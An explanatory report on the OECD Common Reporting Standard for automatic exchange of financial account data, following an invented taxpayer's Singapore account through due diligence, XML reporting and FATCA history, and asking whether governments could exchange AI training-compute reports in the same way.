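# The OECD Common Reporting Standard as a model for exchanging training-run reports between countries

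## Tax data exchange and training-run reports: the background

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is a set of rules under which tax authorities tell each other, once a year and without waiting for a request, what financial accounts foreigners hold in their countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that writes many of the world's tax rules, developed it in 2014 after the G20 group of large economies asked the OECD for such a standard. The first exchanges took place in 2017. Tax authorities from 116 jurisdictions have since joined in, and in 2024 alone they passed on data about more than 171 million accounts worth nearly EUR 13 trillion, by the OECD's count. (The word is "jurisdictions" because places such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands run their own tax systems without being states.)

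The OECD also has a "common reporting framework" for AI incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Despite its similar name, this framework is separate from the CRS and has nothing to do with tax.

### What a tax authority cannot see

Many states tax their residents on income from anywhere in the world, but these taxes are hard to enforce. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) gives the example of a French household. If the household keeps its savings at a French bank, the bank reports the income to the French tax authority, so the household cannot hide it. If it used a Swiss bank when the paper was written, nobody reported the income, and France had to rely on what the household declared. French officials could not order the Swiss bank to report the income because a tax administration's powers stop at its own border, as the OECD's *Model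 Manual on Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2021) explains.

Nobody knows exactly how much money was hidden from tax authorities. Zucman had earlier put it at around 8 percent of households' financial wealth worldwide. The estimates collected in the OECD's *International aspects of the taxation of household savings* range from $6–7 trillion to $22 trillion, which suggests how little information was available.

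So the information has to come from the other state. There are three ways to get it, and the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), a treaty that since a 2010 amendment has been open to countries outside Europe and the OECD, gives each its own article:

- *Exchange on request.* One authority asks another about particular persons or transactions, typically in the middle of an audit. The other must go and find the answer, even if it has no use for the information itself.
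- *Spontaneous exchange.* An authority comes across something that suggests another country is losing tax, and forwards it unprompted.
- *Automatic exchange.* Two or more authorities agree in advance on categories of data and on a procedure, and then send everything in those categories on a regular date, whether or not they suspect anyone. A country might, for instance, routinely report all the dividends its companies pay to foreigners.

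All three go through a "competent authority", the office in each country that may send and receive such data. It is usually part of the tax administration. An auditor in Lyon who wants a bank statement from Zurich must ask the French authority to request it, rather than writing directly to a Swiss counterpart.

### Why requests were not enough

Until 2017, countries exchanged tax information mostly on request. The information had to be "foreseeably relevant" to the asking state's tax laws, and the OECD's standard ruled out "fishing expeditions". Johannesen and Zucman explain that, in practice, France needed a well-documented suspicion about a specific taxpayer and could not ask Switzerland for a list of all French residents with accounts there. Authorities that did not know which of their residents were hiding money had the biggest problem, but they had no basis for a request.

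American figures show how little came of requests for tax information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in *Tax Administration* (2011) that the United States completed 894 requests to other countries between 2006 and 2010, covering all kinds of tax matters. Most requests, including incoming ones, took about 50 to 200 days. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each of the 894 requests had named a different one of those clients, they would have covered less than 5 percent of the total.

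Automatic exchange already existed at the time, and on a far larger scale. It brought the US tax authority about 2.1 million records a year, from 25 treaty partners according to Accounting Today's *IRS Needs Better Data on Information Sharing with Foreign Countries*. But partners sent these records voluntarily. As GAO notes, the agreements required them only to answer specific requests.

In April 2009 the G20 tried to make requests work by threatening tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 information exchange treaties. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of these were with other havens, which counted towards the 12 but didn't help any country collect tax. Johannesen and Zucman studied the effect of the treaties using restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much each country's residents held in the banks of 13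 havens, in each quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They found that a treaty between a country and a haven cut the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11 percent. But total deposits in all havens were the same two years into the crackdown as at the start, because deposits had moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country.

After France and Switzerland amended their tax treaty in August 2009, one of France's richest people was taped discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. After the tapes reached the newspapers, the money went back to France.

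The 11 percent figure is rough because the deposit data mix households with multinational companies and assign to the wrong country accounts that people hold through shell companies in Panama or the British Virgin Islands. The evidence of relocation is stronger, since deposits rose specifically in havens without a treaty. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one "big bang" agreement among many countries would work better than treaties between pairs of countries.

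Requests do have some use, though. Their defenders argued that even a small chance of detection deters some people, and the OECD's *Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* credits them with nearly EUR 7.5 billion in extra tax over ten years. They also work much better once automatic exchange has supplied a name to ask about, so countries now use both.

The CRS made reporting by financial institutions the first step, so a tax authority no longer has to suspect an account's owner before it receives the records. Banks, funds and insurers ("reporting institutions") must find out where their customers are tax resident, a procedure known as due diligence. They report those resident abroad to their own tax authority, which sends the records to the customers' countries of residence. The OECD counted 11 million accounts in the first year of exchange and 47 million in the second.

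### Counting the computation behind an AI model

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI also have trouble seeing what they mean to oversee. Developers build a modern AI model by *training* it: the model learns from vast amounts of data, and this takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. One such process, from start to finish, is a training run. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a different quantity, the speed of the hardware, and the two relate as litres do to litres per minute:

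training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak in actual use × seconds of running time

A training run on 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), uses about 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their peak. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have required reports at that level.

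Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but it is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Thousands of chips in a power-hungry data centre are hard to hide, and the computation they perform can be measured. More compute also tends to mean a more capable model, but the link is loose, and the same paper warns that some specialised models are dangerous with very little compute. A count of FLOP therefore finds the largest projects, which are not always the riskiest.

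Many developers rent their chips from a *compute provider*, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The provider knows who the customer is and how much computing power it has used.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes applying banking's "know your customer" rules to companies that rent out computing power. It responds to a gap in American export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. Banks must establish who their clients are and who owns or controls them, and compute providers would do the same for any customer whose total usage exceeded a set number of FLOP. Providers could calculate this from the chip-hours they bill, without looking at the customer's code or data.

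Their scheme was narrower than general reporting of training runs. Providers would keep records on all customers above the threshold but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on a sanctions list, had unclear funding, or wanted far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed. Sastry and colleagues describe a broader version, in which both cloud providers and developers would have to report training compute. They list it among the measures governments could take, but the list is more a set of options than a recommendation, and the 19 co-authors say they differ widely on which measures would be desirable.

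*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the compute provider's role in more detail. Governments mostly rely on what AI companies say about themselves, and the companies have growing reasons to slant what they say. Officials could check those statements against a provider's records. The paper defines a compute provider as any firm that makes computing power available for AI, even if only to its own staff. Otherwise, a developer with its own data centres could avoid oversight as a provider by calling the work internal. The check is weaker for such developers because they report on themselves.

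Providers have incomplete information too. A bill shows how much computing a customer could have done, which sets only an upper bound on the size of any single training run. The customer might have trained one large model or several small ones, served a finished model to the public, or left the rented chips idle part of the time. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably distinguish these cases using technical data such as network traffic and power use, without reading anything confidential, but they list resistance to deliberate evasion as an open problem.

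### One training run, three countries

Suppose a company in Canada trains a large model on chips rented from an American cloud provider and housed in a Malaysian data centre, and suppose all three countries have reporting laws.

Canada can order the developer to report the run, but the records that would confirm the report belong to an American company. The United States can order that company to report, and so learns about a Canadian developer that it does not regulate. Under the 2023 executive order, for example, American providers were to report large training runs by foreign customers. Malaysia can inspect a building that uses a great deal of electricity, but the contract identifying its user may be in an office in Seattle. The government best placed to supervise the developer therefore has only the developer's own report, while the independent evidence is in a country with no duty to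 share it. France was in much the same position with its residents' Swiss bank accounts.

A developer could also avoid reporting by splitting a training run between providers. Bank customers used to break up large transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks had to report them, a practice called structuring, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could do 6 × 10²⁵ with a provider in one country, then continue training the same model for another 6 × 10²⁵ with a provider in a second. The total would exceed the threshold, but neither provider would report anything. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, though American antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. Exchanging reports between governments would help only if the threshold were low enough for each half to be reported.

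Heim and colleagues write that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI development could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. Johannesen and Zucman measured such a movement in bank deposits after 2009, but for AI development it is still a prediction. Tens of thousands of advanced chips are much harder to relocate than a bank balance, though renting chips that are already in another country is easier.

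Both papers call for countries to align their rules. Each country would then produce similar reports, but the American report on the Canadian company would still stay in Washington. Canada could ask for it only if it knew there was something to ask about, and requests had the same weakness in tax. Alternatively, the American authority could send Ottawa its reports on all Canadian customers above the threshold on a fixed date every year, as tax authorities now do with bank account information. Could states exchange training-run reports routinely in the same way?

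## One bank account followed through the yearly exchange

Claire Morel, an invented taxpayer, lives in Lyon. On 1 March 2025 she opens a savings account at Harbour Bank in Singapore, also invented, and deposits 400,000 Singapore dollars (SGD) at 2.4 percent annual interest. By 31 December she has earned ten months' interest, 400,000 × 0.024 × 10/12 = SGD 8,000, so the account holds SGD 408,000. If everything works, the French tax authority has both the interest and the balance by 30 September 2026.

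### Opening the account

The OECD's governing council adopted the original text of the CRS on 15 July 2014 as an annex to its *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange*. The CRS requires Harbour Bank to obtain a *self-certification* from Morel when she opens the account. This is a statement, often part of the application form, in which she names the country or countries where she is resident for tax purposes and gives her date of birth and taxpayer identification number (TIN), which in France has 13 digits.

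The bank must then check whether the statement is reasonable given the other information it holds, such as the identity documents that anti-money-laundering law already requires it to collect. If Morel claims to live only in Dubai but gives a home address in Lyon, the bank cannot rely on her form. If she later tells the bank that she has moved to Lisbon, it needs a new self-certification.

This procedure does not require the bank to ask the French authority whether Morel is resident in France, so a false statement can get through if the customer's papers match it. Some countries grant residence or citizenship in return for an investment or a fee, and a customer can show a bank the resulting documents while still living in Lyon. In October 2018 the OECD responded with guidance that suggests extra questions for banks to ask customers with documents from high-risk schemes. The guidance is now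 part of the official commentary on the CRS, according to the OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2023).

No minimum balance applies to an account that a person opens now, so Harbour Bank would have to report Morel's account even if it held only SGD 50.

### Accounts that were already open

When a country joins the exchange, many of its banks' customers have never filled in a self-certification, and the CRS does not require the banks to get one from all of them. For older accounts held by individuals, the banks mostly search their own records, and they search more thoroughly when an account holds more money.

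In Singapore, a "new" account is one opened on or after 1 January 2017. The date also appears in the Government Gazette's *Income Tax (International Tax Compliance Agreements) (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*. The amounts below are in US dollars and apply to all of a customer's accounts combined.

| Who holds the account | When it was opened | Balance | What the bank must do |
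|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 2017 or later | Any | Obtain a self-certification and check it |
| A person | Before 2017 | Up to $1 million | Rely on a documented home address, or search its computer records for signs of foreign residence |
| A person | Before 2017 | Over $1 million | Search its computer records, search paper files for anything the computer lacks, and ask the customer's relationship manager |
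| A company or trust | 2017 or later | Any | Obtain a self-certification and, for a shell company, identify the people behind it |
| A company or trust | Before 2017 | Up to $250,000 | Nothing, unless the balance is above $250,000 at the end of a later year |
| A company or trust | Before 2017 | Over $250,000 | Establish where it is resident and, for a shell company, identify the people behind it |

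Suppose Morel had opened her account in 2009, and the bank had no documents to support her address. It would search its database for six signs of French residence:

- a note that she is resident in France
- a French postal or home address
- a French telephone number, if she has given no Singaporean one
- a standing instruction to transfer money to an account in France (this does not count for a plain savings account)
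- a power of attorney for somebody with a French address
- an instruction to hold her mail, or to send it care of somebody in France, if the bank has no other address for her

If the bank finds any of the first five signs, it must treat her as a French resident unless her paperwork shows otherwise. If the signs point to several countries, it must treat her as resident in all of them.

Held mail is a special case because it doesn't show where the customer lives, though it suits someone who doesn't want bank letters arriving at home. If held mail is all the bank finds, it has to search its paper files or ask the customer. If it still learns nothing, it reports the account as "undocumented", and its own tax authority is supposed to follow up.

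For accounts above $1 million, the paper search covers documents the bank obtained in the last five years. If the relationship manager, the employee who looks after the client, actually knows that the client lives in France, the bank must report the account even if its files don't show this.

A bank must add together all of a customer's accounts with it and its sister companies, but only if its computer systems link them, for example through a client number. A company with $200,000 in each of two unlinked systems could therefore escape review, because neither balance exceeds the $250,000 threshold. The $250,000 exemption covers only old accounts held by companies, so it matters less every year as customers close them.

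### When a company holds the money

To avoid being the bank's customer herself, Morel could set up a company in the British Virgin Islands, say Blue Heron Ltd, and have it open the account. A reporting system that used only the name on the account would then assign the money to the British Virgin Islands, as Johannesen and Zucman's deposit statistics did with such accounts.

The CRS requires the bank to identify the people who control certain companies, called *passive* companies. In the basic test, a company is passive if at least half of its income comes from sources such as interest and dividends, or at least half of its assets are held to produce such income. (A company that meets this test can still count as active on other grounds, for instance in its first 24 months if it is preparing to start a real business.) Blue Heron owns only a bank account, so it is passive.

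Harbour Bank must then identify the company's *controlling persons*, the individuals who control it. The definition follows the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. A trust's controlling persons include the person who set it up, the trustees, the beneficiaries and anyone else with ultimate control. Morel owns Blue Heron, so the bank reports the company's name, address and TIN together with her details. The record goes to France because she lives there, regardless of where the company is registered.

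All this depends on the bank knowing that Blue Heron is passive. For a new account, it learns this mainly from Blue Heron. Unless the bank has, or can find publicly, information showing that the company is active, it must rely on the company's self-certification. If Morel declares that Blue Heron trades in machine parts, and the bank has no reason to doubt her, her name does not reach France. Any record would name only the company and would go to the company's country of residence.

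The CRS treats a professionally managed investment company as a financial institution, so the company itself must report its owners to the tax authority where it is located. If someone places the company in a country outside the exchange to avoid this, Harbour Bank must treat it as passive and report the people who control it. This rule works as long as the bank itself is in a participating country.

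### What the bank reports

For Morel's savings account, the bank's report contains:

- her name, address, country of residence, TIN and date of birth
- the account number
- the bank's name and identifying number
- the balance on 31 December, SGD 408,000
- the interest for the year, SGD 8,000

For an account that holds shares and bonds, the bank would separately list interest, dividends, other income and the gross proceeds of sales, meaning the full sale price rather than the profit. If Morel bought shares for $95,000 and sold them for $100,000, the report would show $100,000, and the French authority would have to find out the purchase price some other way. For a life insurance policy with a cash value, the bank or insurer reports the amount the customer would get by cashing it in.

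The report lists no transactions and gives only the year-end balance. If Morel moved SGD 390,000 out of the account on 30 December and back on 2 January, the reported balance would be SGD 18,000. The report would still show about SGD 8,000 in interest, which is 44 percent of that balance, so an attentive official could notice. If she closed the account in December, the report would show the closure and the year's interest but no balance.

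The CRS exempts many pension accounts and other products with a low risk of tax evasion. It also does not cover property that somebody owns directly, because that is not a financial asset. If Morel bought a flat in Singapore with her savings, no bank would report the flat.

### From the bank to the Singaporean tax authority

Harbour Bank reports to the Inland Revenue Authority of Singapore (IRAS), not directly to France. According to the IRAS page *Common Reporting Standard (CRS)*, a bank must register by 31 March and file its return for the previous year by 31 May. A bank with nobody to report still submits a "nil return", so that IRAS can distinguish it from one that failed to file.

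IRAS publishes a list of "reportable jurisdictions", the countries whose residents the bank must report, and it released the list for 2025 on 2 February 2026. If an account holder is a resident of a country that is not on the list, the bank has nothing to report for that country.

IRAS collects the returns of all the banks, funds and insurers, sorts the accounts by the customers' countries of residence and prepares a separate data set for each partner country. Morel's account goes into the French set, along with the accounts that other French residents hold in Singapore. If she were resident in both France and Portugal, it would go into both sets.

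The OECD's standard gives tax authorities nine months from the end of the calendar year to send the data, so the deadline is 30 September. French taxpayers declare their 2025 income in the spring of 2026, and the French tax authority can check their returns against the foreign data when it arrives a few months later.

### The legal basis

The OECD's recommendation is not legally binding on Harbour Bank or Singapore. The bank's duty comes from Part 20B of Singapore's Income Tax Act and a set of 2016 regulations, which write the CRS into domestic law. Every participating country needs some equivalent, since a treaty between governments would not normally set out what a bank must ask its customers.

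IRAS also needs legal authority to give a foreign government data about a bank's customers. That authority comes from the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters. Article 6 of the Convention allows automatic exchange but leaves the tax authorities to agree on what they will send and how. For the CRS, they have agreed on this in the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement (CRS MCAA).

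The CRS MCAA is a multilateral agreement, but it operates between pairs of countries. According to IRAS, an exchange between two signatories begins only when both have filed the required notifications and each has listed the other as a partner. The countries don't have to negotiate the text again for each pair. With 116 jurisdictions, a separate agreement for every pair would require 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 agreements. Singapore first signed ten bilateral agreements between September 2016 and March 2017, including ones with Britain and Norway, and then signed the multilateral agreement in June 2017. France is not among the ten, so Morel's record is sent under the CRS MCAA.

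The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) describes a commitment by participants to exchange with every jurisdiction that wants their data and meets the confidentiality standards, so the listing requirement does not leave a country free to choose only friendly countries. Singapore sent data to 50 partners in 2018 and 86 in 2025, and France went from 62 to 87. These counts include partners for which the banks looked and found no accounts.

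None of this gives France any power over Harbour Bank. If French officials suspect that the bank's reports are wrong, they can notify IRAS. Under the OECD's model agreement for two countries, IRAS would then have to take all appropriate measures that its own law allows. The model also lets a country suspend the exchange at once if its partner seriously breaks the rules, for example by failing to protect the data, sending too little information or exempting so many accounts that the exchange loses its purpose. Ending the agreement takes 12 months' notice, and data that a country has already received stay confidential afterwards.

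### The record as a computer file

The tax authorities exchange the data in XML (Extensible Markup Language), a text format that puts a label on either side of each item so that a computer can distinguish an account balance from a date of birth. A *schema* fixes the labels, their order and the values allowed for each. Because all participants use the same CRS schema, French software can read a file from Singapore, Brazil or Jersey without conversion.

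A shortened and simplified version of Morel's record might look like this:

```
<MessageSpec>
  <TransmittingCountry>SG</TransmittingCountry>
  <ReceivingCountry>FR</ReceivingCountry>
  <MessageRefId>SG2025FR000417</MessageRefId>
  <ReportingPeriod>2025-12-31</ReportingPeriod>
</MessageSpec>
<ReportingFI>
  <Name>Harbour Bank</Name>
</ReportingFI>
<AccountReport>
  <DocTypeIndic>OECD1</DocTypeIndic>
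  <DocRefId>SG2025HB0088213</DocRefId>
  <AccountNumber>5520-118-734</AccountNumber>
  <AccountHolder>
    <ResCountryCode>FR</ResCountryCode>
    <TIN issuedBy="FR">1234567890123</TIN>
    <Name>Claire Morel</Name>
    <Address>8 rue des Exemples, Lyon</Address>
    <BirthDate>1971-05-14</BirthDate>
  </AccountHolder>
  <AccountBalance currCode="SGD">408000.00</AccountBalance>
  <Payment>
    <Type>CRS502</Type>
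    <PaymentAmnt currCode="SGD">8000.00</PaymentAmnt>
  </Payment>
</AccountReport>
```

The top block is the message header, which identifies the tax administration sending the file, as the OECD's *Common Reporting Standard User Guide* explains. Here it also gives the receiving country and the year. The next block names the reporting institution. The account report follows, and a real file would have many of them. CRS502 is the code for interest.

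Each account report has a unique reference, the "DocRefId", which may never be reused. This makes it possible to correct mistakes. Harbour Bank's original record carries the code OECD1, which marks new data. Suppose the bank discovers in November that it typed SGD 80,000 of interest instead of 8,000. It resubmits the record with the right amount, a new reference and the code OECD2, for "correction", and quotes the reference of the faulty record. The French computer can then replace that record. Without unique references, the French authority might take the second version for a second account. If the bank had confused Morel with another customer and she had no account there, it would use OECD3, for "deletion".

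The French authority also replies in a set format, the OECD's *Common Reporting Standard Status Message XML Schema*, which lets it tell IRAS whether the file as a whole, or individual records in it, contained errors. A computer can detect a missing field this way, but not that Morel lied about where she lives.

The OECD's *Amended Common Reporting Standard XML Schema* says that banks can use the same schema to file with their own tax authority where domestic law permits. Singapore has its banks do this, so its tax authority, IRAS, receives the data in nearly the same form as it sends them to other countries.

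The file travels through the Common Transmission System, which all exchanging jurisdictions use. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes manages the system. The Global Forum is a body of 172 jurisdictions, with a secretariat at the OECD, that monitors how countries carry out the exchange. Before sending the file, IRAS encrypts it with a one-off key, then encrypts that key with the French authority's public key. Only the French authority has the private key needed to decrypt the one-off key, so the system's operator cannot read the file.

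### Finding the taxpayer

A record is useful to the French authority only if it can tell which taxpayer the record belongs to. With the TIN, the authority can find Morel's file directly. Without it, officials or their software have to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which takes longer and can go wrong because people move, marry and share names, and foreign banks misspell them.

For this reason the CRS requires the TIN for every new account, with exceptions for countries that do not issue one or do not require its collection. IRAS publishes a spreadsheet of the numbers each country uses, which helps banks notice a missing or implausible one. The rules are looser for old accounts. If the bank has no TIN or date of birth on file, it may report the account without them, but it must make reasonable efforts to obtain both by the end of the second year after it identified the account as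 reportable. The hardest records to match are therefore likely to concern old accounts, some of which people opened when they had little reason to fear discovery.

Once the authority has found Morel's file, it can compare the record with her tax return. French law requires her to declare both the foreign account and the interest. If both are on her return, there is nothing more to do. If either is missing, the authority can write to her, open an audit or ask Singapore for the full bank statements through an exchange on request.

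A difference between the record and the return does not prove evasion. Singapore may classify a payment differently under its tax law than France does under its own. The amounts are in Singapore dollars, so their value in euros depends on the exchange rate. France taxes income by calendar year, the same period the record covers, but the British tax year runs to 5 April, so a British official would have to compare two different periods. If Morel shared the account with her brother, the bank would, under the 2014 rules, report the full balance and interest for each of them without showing that the account was joint.

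The SGD 408,000 is not income, but it lets the authority ask where Morel got the money and whether she paid tax on it when she received it.

### New fields and a new format

The OECD revised the CRS on 8 June 2023, after its first full review of the standard. Several of the changes deal with the weaknesses that appear in Morel's case. The original fields identified the customer and gave the amounts, but banks knew other things that would help the receiving authority to interpret them. Under the OECD's revised rules, a record also states:

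- whether the bank has a valid self-certification
- whether the account is new or old, which tells the authority how thoroughly the bank had to check it
- whether it is a joint account, and how many people hold it
- what type of account it is
- what role a controlling person has, so that an owner looks different from a hired director

The OECD also closed some gaps in the checks. A customer with two tax residences could previously use the "tie-breaker" rule in a tax treaty to name only one country to the bank, so the other country received nothing. Such customers must now name both. If a bank exceptionally fails to get a self-certification for a new account in time, it must search its records as it would for an old account until it has the form. The revised standard also covers certain electronic money products and central bank digital currencies, which can substitute for a bank account.

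Another change could eventually make self-certification less dependent on the customer's honesty. A bank may now rely on a "government verification service", in which the tax authority of the customer's home country directly confirms the customer's identity and residence. The bank can report that confirmation in place of a TIN. In Morel's case, Harbour Bank would get the confirmation from the French tax authority. But banks don't have to use such a service, and it helps only where a government offers one.

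The extra fields need a new version of the schema, 3.0, which all countries are to use from 2027. In a note for Singaporean institutions, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists four of the schema's new elements: "SelfCert", "AccountType", "DDProcedure" (due diligence procedure) and "EquityInterestType", which concerns people with a stake in an investment entity such as a trust.

Countries will switch to the new format together but adopt the new rules at different times. According to the OECD, 84 of 124 jurisdictions told the Global Forum in 2025 that they planned to begin exchanging under the revised rules in 2027. The other 40 wanted one to three more years, mostly to change their laws. Some chose 2028 so they could legislate for the revised CRS and the new crypto-asset reporting rules at the same time.

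Singapore is one of the later countries to adopt the revised rules. They will apply there only to data from 2027 onwards, which Singapore will first send in September 2028. But from 1 January 2027, IRAS will accept only version 3.0 files, even for corrections to earlier years. If Harbour Bank finds another mistake in Morel's 2025 record next February, it will have to correct it in the new format. Until the September 2028 exchange, the French authority will get version 3.0 files from Singapore based on the old rules.

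The change will still be incomplete after that. If an account was open at the end of 2026, a Singaporean institution has to report the roles of the people behind it for 2027 and 2028 only if it can find those roles by electronic search, according to the Government Gazette. This concession will no longer apply to the data for 2029, which France should receive in 2030, seven years after the OECD agreed on the change.

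### The size of the exchange

The most recent worldwide totals, for 2024, are 171 million accounts and almost EUR 13 trillion. That is about EUR 76,000 per account, so Morel's account is larger than average but not extraordinary. By late 2025, 116 jurisdictions had begun exchanging data and 13 more had committed to start by 2028, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

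For 2025, the tax news site RegFollower reports that Asian tax authorities received data on 76 million foreign accounts worth EUR 4.1 trillion.

In 2024, developing countries sent data on 21 million accounts worth EUR 440 billion and received data on 53 million worth EUR 2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). The accounts they learned about were worth about six times as much as those they reported. One would expect this if their wealthy residents bank in places like Singapore and Switzerland while few Swiss people keep savings in, say, Ghana. A financial centre may send more information than it receives, and its banks do much of the reporting.

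The totals are a poor measure of tax evasion. They include accounts whose owners had always declared them, and a joint account with holders in two countries can appear in both countries' data at its full value. They also cover only what the banks found and reported.

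## The United States, which set off the exchange and stayed outside it

The worldwide totals leave out accounts at American banks, because the United States has never joined the CRS. Yet the CRS copies much of the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010 after the 2008 scandal over Americans' undeclared Swiss accounts.

### A 30 percent charge on foreign banks

FATCA requires banks, funds and insurers outside the United States to find their American customers and report the customers' names, balances and income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. American officials have no direct power over a bank in Vienna, but most large banks own American shares and bonds, for themselves or for their customers, and the companies that pay the interest and dividends are subject to American law. If a foreign bank does not comply, the payer must withhold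 30 percent of certain payments to it, as Noked explains in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* (2019).

Suppose a bank in Vienna holds $500 million of American bonds that pay 4 percent. It earns $20 million a year from them and would lose $6 million of that if it refused to report. The loss depends on how much the bank invests in the United States, not on how much tax its American customers evade, so a bank with three American customers would lose as much as one with three thousand if both held the same investments.

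A bank that did not comply could not avoid the 30 percent charge by collecting its American income through a bank that did. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), the standard text for agreements with other governments, some complying banks had to withhold the 30 percent when they passed on such payments, and others had to give the payer the information it needed to withhold it. For 2015 and 2016, complying banks also had to report the name of every non-complying institution they had paid.

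A bank with only a few American customers could also drop them. GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) describes banks that closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. One American abroad told GAO that banks in his country would take an American customer with more than $500,000. The number of Americans who gave up their citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, and GAO's interviewees named FATCA as a reason in some of these cases.

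### From a threat to agreements between governments

Many foreign banks could not legally comply because their countries' laws stopped them from giving customer data to the IRS. They would have had to break the law at home or lose 30 percent of their American income. In July 2012 the US Treasury published a model agreement to resolve this. It had worked out the text with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Treasury Releases Model Agreement for Foreign Tax Compliance* (2012).

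Under what became Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, a later alternative, they report directly to the IRS. Noked counts 92 jurisdictions that had signed a Model 1 agreement by June 2019 and 11 that had signed a Model 2 agreement. Ten more had agreed in substance.

These agreements made the 30 percent charge a last resort. As long as the partner country delivers the data, the United States treats its banks as compliant. If a bank seriously fails to report, the IRS notifies the partner's authority, which must deal with the bank under the partner's own law. The United States treats the bank as non-participating, which exposes it to the charge, only if the failure is unresolved after 18 months. A partner that finds an American bank at fault can also notify the IRS, but the model agreement gives the partner no penalty to impose if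 the failure continues.

Many of the reports that FATCA produced were not usable. By September 2017 the IRS had about 8.8 million new account records from foreign institutions, and more than 4.3 million of them had a missing or invalid taxpayer number. The IRS gave many banks until the end of 2019 to collect the numbers for older accounts. Even so, the law seems to have had some effect on evasion. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* (2022), cites a study by De Simone, Lester and Markle, who found that the law cut investment into the United States from tax havens by 21 percent between 2012 and 2015. The drop would be consistent with Americans having used secret accounts abroad to invest at home.

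### How the tax havens came in

Once foreign banks had to search their records for Americans, other governments wanted them to search for their own taxpayers too. At their St Petersburg summit in September 2013, the leaders of the G20 endorsed automatic exchange as the new global standard, and their finance ministers endorsed the CRS the following February. The United States is a member of the G20 and the OECD, so it took part in requesting and approving the standard.

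The CRS adopted Model 1's reporting route and most of FATCA's definitions and checks. The Common Transmission System, which carries the files, is modelled on the American system. But reporting under the CRS depends only on where customers are tax resident, while FATCA also covers American citizens who live abroad. The CRS also has no withholding tax, so its supporters needed another way to get reluctant states to join.

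The Global Forum first asked all its members, except developing countries without a financial centre, to commit to a date for starting exchanges. In 2014, about 100 jurisdictions committed to start in 2017 or 2018. Those starting in 2017 included the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and Panama were among those starting in 2018.

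Tax havens had several reasons to agree. A haven that joined alone could lose deposits to its competitors, as happened after 2009, but the risk was smaller if they joined at about the same time. Its banks had already paid for much of the necessary work because of FATCA. Refusing could also put it on a blacklist. These pressures came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

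According to the OECD, Dominica and Sint Maarten both committed to start exchanging data in 2018, but Dominica sent none until 2021 and Sint Maarten none until 2022. Türkiye sent data to only one partner in each of its first two years. By late 2025, however, 97 percent of the jurisdictions whose committed start date had passed had begun to exchange data.

The Global Forum also identifies "jurisdictions of relevance", which are countries outside the first round whose absence could undermine the level playing field. It expects them to join by a certain date even if they never volunteered. Thailand joined this way and went from 33 exchange partners in 2023 to 67 in 2025. Jordan and Montenegro should also have started in 2023 but had sent nothing by late 2025. Morocco volunteered to start in 2025 but was not ready, so the Global Forum has named it a jurisdiction of relevance and expects it to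 start by 2028.

The European Union's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions, first published in December 2017, carried stronger consequences. Its criteria included adoption of the CRS, and member states may take measures against a listed country, such as withholding tax on payments to it. The first list named 17 places, including Panama, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, which had reserved certain tax breaks for foreigners. The EU removed South Korea after it agreed to abolish them.

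The EU gave the United States until June 2019 to meet its transparency criteria. Noked, writing that year, considered the threat of a listing credible, but the deadline passed and the EU did not list the country. The June 2019 list did include the American territories of American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

### What the United States sends back

The United States sends data in return under the reciprocal version of a FATCA agreement, but not under the non-reciprocal version. The reciprocal version was for countries that had a tax or information exchange treaty with the United States and could keep the data confidential. American officials decided case by case which countries qualified, as Schreiber reported in the Journal of Accountancy in 2012.

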